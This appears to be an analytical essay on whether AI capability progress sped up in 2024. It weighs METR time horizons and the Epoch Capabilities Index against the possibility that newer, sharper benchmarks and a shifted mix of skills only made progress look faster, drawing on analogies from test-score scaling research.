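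The available evidence doesn't favour hours as a measure of value. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job didn't correlate with a model's success rate. Prices should roughly reflect the hours a job takes, and METR can't explain why the correlation is missing. METR also says that doubling a model's time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An assistant with twice the horizon may need help half as often, but each intervention takes longer because there is more work to check and the failures are more complicated. The METR researcher guessed that a doubling might speed up long tasks by a factor of only about 1.2.

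The logarithm also has a problem at the top of the scale. METR notes that there is a good argument that a system able to do everything people can do would have an infinite time horizon. If a finite improvement in capability is enough to reach that point, the log horizon must eventually rise faster and faster even if capability rises steadily. So the logarithm may approximate difficulty reasonably well over the range METR has tested (apart from the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes) but poorly beyond it.

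### Tying test scores to schooling and earnings

Education researchers have tried to set the spacing of a scale using outcomes that people value for their own sake. Bond and Lang's work on reading scores, described earlier, shows why they needed to. In the working-paper version, *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (2012), they concluded that choices about the scale probably accounted for all the growth in the Black-White gap in reading scores between the start of kindergarten and first grade. Estimates of such a gap at one age usually depend much less on the scale than estimates of how the gap changes.

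In later work from 2018, Bond and Lang replaced each test score with the average number of years of schooling that children with that score eventually completed. Suppose children who score 40, 50 and 60 complete 12, 12.5 and 15 years on average. The step from 50 to 60 then counts for five times as much as the step from 40 to 50. Relabelling the scores can't change this result, because the same children still complete the same years of schooling.

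Before correction for random error, the rescaled gap still grew quickly in the early school years. Young children's scores contain a lot of this error, so they predict later schooling only weakly, which makes early gaps look too small. After correcting for it, Bond and Lang found a large gap that stayed roughly constant from kindergarten to seventh grade. An outcome can therefore correct a scale's spacing only if the analyst also allows for noise in the scores. AI scales have the same problem, since a new model's value may depend on only a few benchmarks.

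Flavio Cunha and James Heckman faced a related problem when they studied how children acquire skills. To tell whether early or late investment in a child does more good, they had to compare gains at different points on a test scale. In work published in 2008 and, with Susanne Schennach, in 2010, they tied the scores to adult outcomes such as earnings and schooling.

Anyone who uses an outcome such as earnings must still choose between dollars and percentages, much as METR's readers must choose between hours and doublings. A rise from $20,000 to $30,000 equals a rise from $100,000 to $110,000 in dollars, but the first is a gain of 50% and the second a gain of 10%. The advantage of outcomes is that people can argue about which measure matters more to them, whereas hardly anyone has a view on the value of a logit.

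### Outcomes that could anchor a scale of dangerous capability

Forecasters have so far chosen thresholds mostly by judgement. METR picked one month partly because new employees often finish their initial training and begin to produce value around then. That reason is sensible, but we can't infer from it how dangerous a model with a one-month horizon would be.

A randomised trial with novices could measure part of the danger directly. Researchers would give the novices a harmless task, such as a standard laboratory procedure, that uses the same skills as a dangerous one. They would randomly assign each novice to work without AI or with one of several models. Suppose 10% of the novices succeed with a model at 140 on the ECI, 20% with one at 150 and 50% with one at 160. Equal steps on the index would then bring very unequal gains in the success rate. A forecaster could set the threshold at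 a success rate that people consider unacceptable.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 10% and 20%, the trial would need about 200 people in each group, or 800 for three models and a control group. If each person worked for 40 hours at $50 an hour, their pay alone would come to $1.6 million. The result would show how much those models help novices with that task, but not whether people could turn the skill into real harm or how much help stronger models would give. The researchers would also need models without the usual safeguards, since otherwise a refusal could look like a lack of ability.

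Records of real incidents measure harm more directly and cost less to collect. But the number recorded also depends on how many people use a model, how well its safeguards work, how many users want to cause harm and how many incidents are discovered. Analysts would therefore need consistent reporting rules and usage figures, which developers would have to share. Small counts also make it hard to tell a real increase from chance. If there were 10 serious incidents one year and 20 the next, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten even if the rate stayed the same. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a rise from 50 to 100, but by then the harm that the forecast was meant to prevent would already have happened.

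## Telling a change in progress from a change in the benchmarks

A choice of scale that can straighten a trend can also bend one. The best test case is 2024, when both the ECI and METR's time horizon began to rise faster. One explanation is that developers found better ways to train models. Another is that new benchmarks came into use at about the same time, and the scales made that change look like faster progress.

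### The evidence for a speed-up

Ho and colleagues' search for a change in the pace of progress pointed to April 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* repeated the search with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, and found a smaller, later break in METR's time horizons.

| Series | Pace before | Pace after | Ratio | Date of break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues' scale | 0.352 units a year | 0.689 units a year | 1.95 | April 2024 |
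| ECI | 8.3 points a year | 15.5 points a year | 1.85 | April 2024 |
| METR's time horizon | | | 1.4 | October 2024 |

For the ECI, Epoch AI kept only the 17 models that set a record. It tried 5,000 possible break dates, fitted two lines that meet at each one, and chose the date with the smallest total squared error. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so it compared the two-line and one-line fits using the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra parameters. This favoured the break by 13.5 to 1, but the standard correction for small samples reduces that to about 4 to 1. A stricter criterion gave about 6 to 1 without a small-sample correction.

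The pace therefore probably changed, but the size and date of the change are uncertain. The 90% intervals run from 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date.

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, after that interval ended. They could still be the cause, because two lines that meet can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in September, the second line would have to start months earlier to pass through the later points.

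In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI compared eight curves, including one with separate lines for reasoning and other models. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, scored its predictions for the next six months, then moved the date forward and repeated. The separate lines predicted best on the three measures that accelerated, and showed a jump and a steeper slope. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the test couldn't establish a precise growth rate.

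In a forecast, a jump makes the date for crossing every later threshold earlier by the same amount, while a steeper slope shifts distant dates more than near ones.

### Where the data begin

When Ho and colleagues include models from before 2023, their estimate of the average pace falls from 0.55 units a year to 0.42, and the apparent acceleration shrinks to about 1.7 times and moves to the middle of 2024. On this longer series, GPT-5 is about 1.0 units above GPT-4, which is about 0.6 above GPT-3. Ho and colleagues note that many people nevertheless found the advance from GPT-4 to GPT-5 less impressive than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They suggest that the many good models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made the later advance seem smaller, or that the early estimates are unreliable.

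The ECI values that Epoch AI published with its estimate show a more complicated history than two lines can describe:

| Period | First and last record | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Dec 2021 – Mar 2023 | Gopher (104.0) to GPT-4 (125.8) | 17 |
| Mar 2023 – Apr 2024 | GPT-4 (125.8) to GPT-4 Turbo (127.3) | 1.4 |
| Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo (127.3) to Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) | 17 |

On these figures, the year after GPT-4 was the unusual period, when the frontier hardly moved. The first line of Epoch AI's fit averages that pause with the fast progress before it. A series that starts with GPT-4 includes the pause but not the earlier progress, so what follows looks like an unprecedented acceleration, though it may have been a return to the earlier pace.

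The early figures are too uncertain to show whether progress in 2024 was faster than all earlier progress or only faster than in 2023. Gopher's interval runs from 82 to 110, and starting with GLaM instead, a Google model released five days later, lowers the first rate to 13 points a year. Epoch AI says that leaving out the models from before 2023 doesn't substantially change its conclusions, but this comparison depends on those models.

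### How often the method raises a false alarm

Ho and colleagues tested their search on simulated data, where they knew whether progress had sped up. In their main example, capability rose by about 0.55 units a year until a chosen date and faster after it. They simulated 30 benchmarks of steadily increasing difficulty and tested each model on a random quarter of them. They then fitted the scale, looked for the best-fitting break in the trend, and raised an alarm if the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold.

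The 38% false-alarm rate mentioned earlier is an average, and the rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, an alarm would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by only 2.6, even if the method never missed one. The factor would be about 7 at the lowest false-alarm rate and 1.9 at the highest.

Noise affected how hard a change was to detect more than the size of the change did. Increasing the noise eightfold made detection take about four times as long, while an eightfold acceleration was hardly easier to detect than a doubling. The method also assumes that the pace changes on a single date. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* says that real accelerations might be more gradual and that it needs better ways to detect them.

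Ho and colleagues simulated benchmarks that became harder over time, but they specified no change in how sharply the benchmarks separated models. The false-alarm rates therefore don't account for the possibility that the benchmarks themselves changed in 2024. More data would reduce the false alarms caused by noise, but it wouldn't remove an error that affects all the newer benchmarks in the same way.

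### Sharper benchmarks and a different mix of skills

*METR time horizons now 10x year* considers whether the faster growth since 2024 is an artifact of METR's tasks, which cover only coding, and uses the ECI as a check. Lewis doubts that the two scales confirm each other, because the same kind of measurement error could have affected both.

His account of the ECI begins with the many benchmarks released from 2024 onwards, most of them on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Their slopes average about 1.5 times those of older benchmarks, or about 2 times without regularisation, a penalty in the fitting procedure that pulls extreme estimates back.

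Sharper benchmarks don't distort the trend if the fit estimates their slopes correctly. Suppose ability rises by 0.5 units a year, and old benchmarks have a slope of 2 and new ones a slope of 4. Scores then rise by 1 logit a year on the old benchmarks and 2 on the new ones. Dividing by the slopes gives 0.5 units a year for both.

If the fit wrongly gives a new slope of 3, the 2 logits count as 0.67 units, and steady progress seems to speed up by a third. This is roughly what would happen if new benchmarks were really twice as sharp but regularisation reduced the fitted ratio to 1.5. An error of a third is large for a forecast, but well below the 95% that Ho and colleagues found.

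A change in the mix of skills could add to it. Suppose reasoning has always improved by 2 units a year and other skills by 1. If reasoning makes up a quarter of the old benchmarks and three quarters of the new ones, the combined score rises as follows:

| Benchmarks | Share for reasoning | Rise a year |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 1/4 | 1.25 |
| New | 3/4 | 1.75 |

The combined score speeds up by 40%, though no skill improves any faster than before. With these shares, reasoning would need to have improved about four times as fast as the other skills all along to produce the 85% speedup in Epoch AI's estimate.

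The mix of benchmarks seems to matter in practice. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds that Epoch's index differs from Anthropic's own. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch's depends more on advanced mathematics.

Lewis admits that his evidence is far from conclusive. New benchmarks may really be sharper, and the fit may have allowed for this correctly. Or they may only look sharper because most of the tested models are recent. These models score near the ceiling on the easiest benchmarks and near the floor on the hardest, where the slope is hard to estimate. He also accepts that reasoning may matter more at higher levels of capability, in which case newer benchmarks should give it more weight.

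### Where METR's short and long tasks meet

METR tested old and new models on the same tasks, but its suite has a similar division. According to Lewis, about the shortest quarter of the tasks are single steps of programming work, and most of the rest are longer software tasks. Models' scores begin to rise faster once they reach about 25%, roughly where models have completed the first group and are starting to complete the second. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would look faster from that point on.

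Tasks with more steps should separate models more sharply, because gains on each step compound. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task of 20 independent steps rises from 12% to 36%. That is a gain of 0.7 logits on single steps and 1.4 logits on the full task.

This could also explain an odd result from METR. When a METR researcher marked Claude Opus 4.6's failed short tasks as passed, the model's estimated horizon fell by about 25%. Lewis suggests that the fitted curve is a compromise between a gradual decline in success rate on the short tasks and a steep decline on the long tasks, so removing the short failures makes the curve steeper and the horizon shorter.

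If so, METR's standard curve overstates recent horizons, but probably by too little to account for the whole speed-up. A fall of 25% is 0.4 doublings. Suppose the horizon doubled every four months from October 2024, instead of every 5.6 months as on the old trend. Opus 4.6 would then be about 1.1 doublings above the old trend in February 2026. The distortion would explain a little over a third of that gap if earlier models' horizons had no such error, and less if they did.

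The timing also depends on where the two groups meet. Epoch AI lists average scores on METR's original suite of 21% for GPT-3.5, 36% for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 48% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. If the groups met at 25% on that suite too, GPT-4 passed the boundary more than a year before the speed-up. If they met at 39%, the share of single-step tasks among the original 170, a version of GPT-4 passed it in November 2023, which fits Lewis's account better.

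A reader of *How to game the METR plot* reran one of METR's analyses without the single-step tasks. Average success fell by 7.6 points with each doubling of task length, compared with 7.2 points with those tasks included. This is only weak evidence against Lewis, because the average covers many models. If the models' abilities vary widely, average success declines gradually with task length even if each model's success drops sharply.

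### What other series show

Epoch AI built its mathematics index from results on individual questions, with a separate difficulty and slope for each question. This index also accelerated. A shift from general knowledge to mathematics can't explain the acceleration, because every question was mathematical. But mathematics is one of the subjects developers trained reasoning models for, so the result doesn't show that other skills accelerated.

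Epoch AI also checked whether frequent releases were creating the trend. In one version of the analysis, it filled in values between records so that a company couldn't make progress look faster by releasing more models. The conclusions held. However, these checks started from ability values Epoch AI had already estimated, so they couldn't detect whether the scale itself had stretched.

WeirdML is the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. It is a useful contrast because it is a single benchmark that covers the whole period. Epoch AI suggests that recent training may have helped less under WeirdML's limits on attempts and tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed a change.

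*WeirdML Time Horizons*, by the benchmark's creator, converts the results into horizons. They doubled about every five months overall, but the gains were uneven:

| Period | Horizon | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 – June 2024 | 24 minutes to 1.9 hours | 5.3 |
| June 2024 – Sept 2024 | 1.9 to 6.2 hours | 1.8 |
| Sept 2024 – Feb 2026 | 6.2 to 37.7 hours | 6.5 |

The first reasoning model in the series brought a large jump, but growth afterwards was no faster than before. The interval for GPT-4's horizon runs from 4 to 51 minutes, so the growth rate before the jump is very uncertain. Still, the series suggests that reasoning models could have raised capability once without permanently speeding up its growth.

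Ho and colleagues found that models' estimated abilities hardly differ between benchmarks that AI companies report and those they don't. But they used only benchmarks from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups similar in difficulty, so the comparison can't show whether newer benchmarks favour newer models more than older benchmarks did.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

One test would score each model only on benchmarks that existed before its release. Researchers then couldn't have designed the benchmarks around that model's strengths, though developers could still have trained the model for the benchmarks. The main difficulty is that newer models can score close to 100% on older benchmarks, which makes their capabilities hard to tell apart. On a benchmark with a slope of 3 where GPT-4 scores 50%, GPT-5 would score 96% at its actual level, and would still score 93% if capability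 had risen by only 0.35 units a year since GPT-4. A few errors in the answer key could hide that difference, so the test needs old benchmarks that were very hard when they appeared.

A second test would let a benchmark's slope differ between models released before and after the 2024 break. If the speed-up disappeared, a change in how the benchmark relates to the models would be a likely cause. But some benchmarks must keep the same slope and difficulty for all models, to connect the older models' scale to the newer models' scale. Without that connection, the fit could attribute real progress to a change in the benchmarks. In the nearest published check, Zhu found that six of nine anchor benchmarks behaved differently for models from different years, but Zhu was studying prices and didn't test the 2024 break.

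Researchers could also fit the index only to benchmarks with similar slopes on both sides of the break. This would prevent a rise in sharpness from being mistaken for faster progress, but the fit would be noisier because it would use fewer scores. They would also have to check that the benchmarks tested a similar mix of skills throughout, because equal slopes don't guarantee this.

A simulation could show how much benchmarks would have to change for Lewis's explanation to work. With a few modifications, Ho and colleagues' existing set-up could keep the pace of progress constant while making benchmarks released from 2024 onward 1.5 or 2 times as sharp, giving reasoning more weight, or changing the shape of the benchmarks' curves. If small changes regularly made the pace appear to double, the 2024 result would be weak evidence of acceleration. Lewis's explanation would become much less plausible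 if the effect appeared only with changes much larger than those in real benchmarks.

As of November 2026, nobody appears to have published any of these four tests for the 2024 break. Lewis expects the speed-up to still appear under the first test and under a different link function.

On 4 November 2026, Epoch AI reported moving the index to a Bayesian model. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that this model builds uncertainty into the estimates. A test of Lewis's account should include recalculating the slopes with the new model, since it may handle poorly measured benchmarks differently.

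*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single ability score with four, because one number can't represent both people and AI models well. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles but score near chance on difficult science questions, while many AI models show the opposite pattern. Looking for a break on each of the four axes would help show whether models improved faster at many skills in 2024, or mainly at those that the newer benchmarks emphasise.
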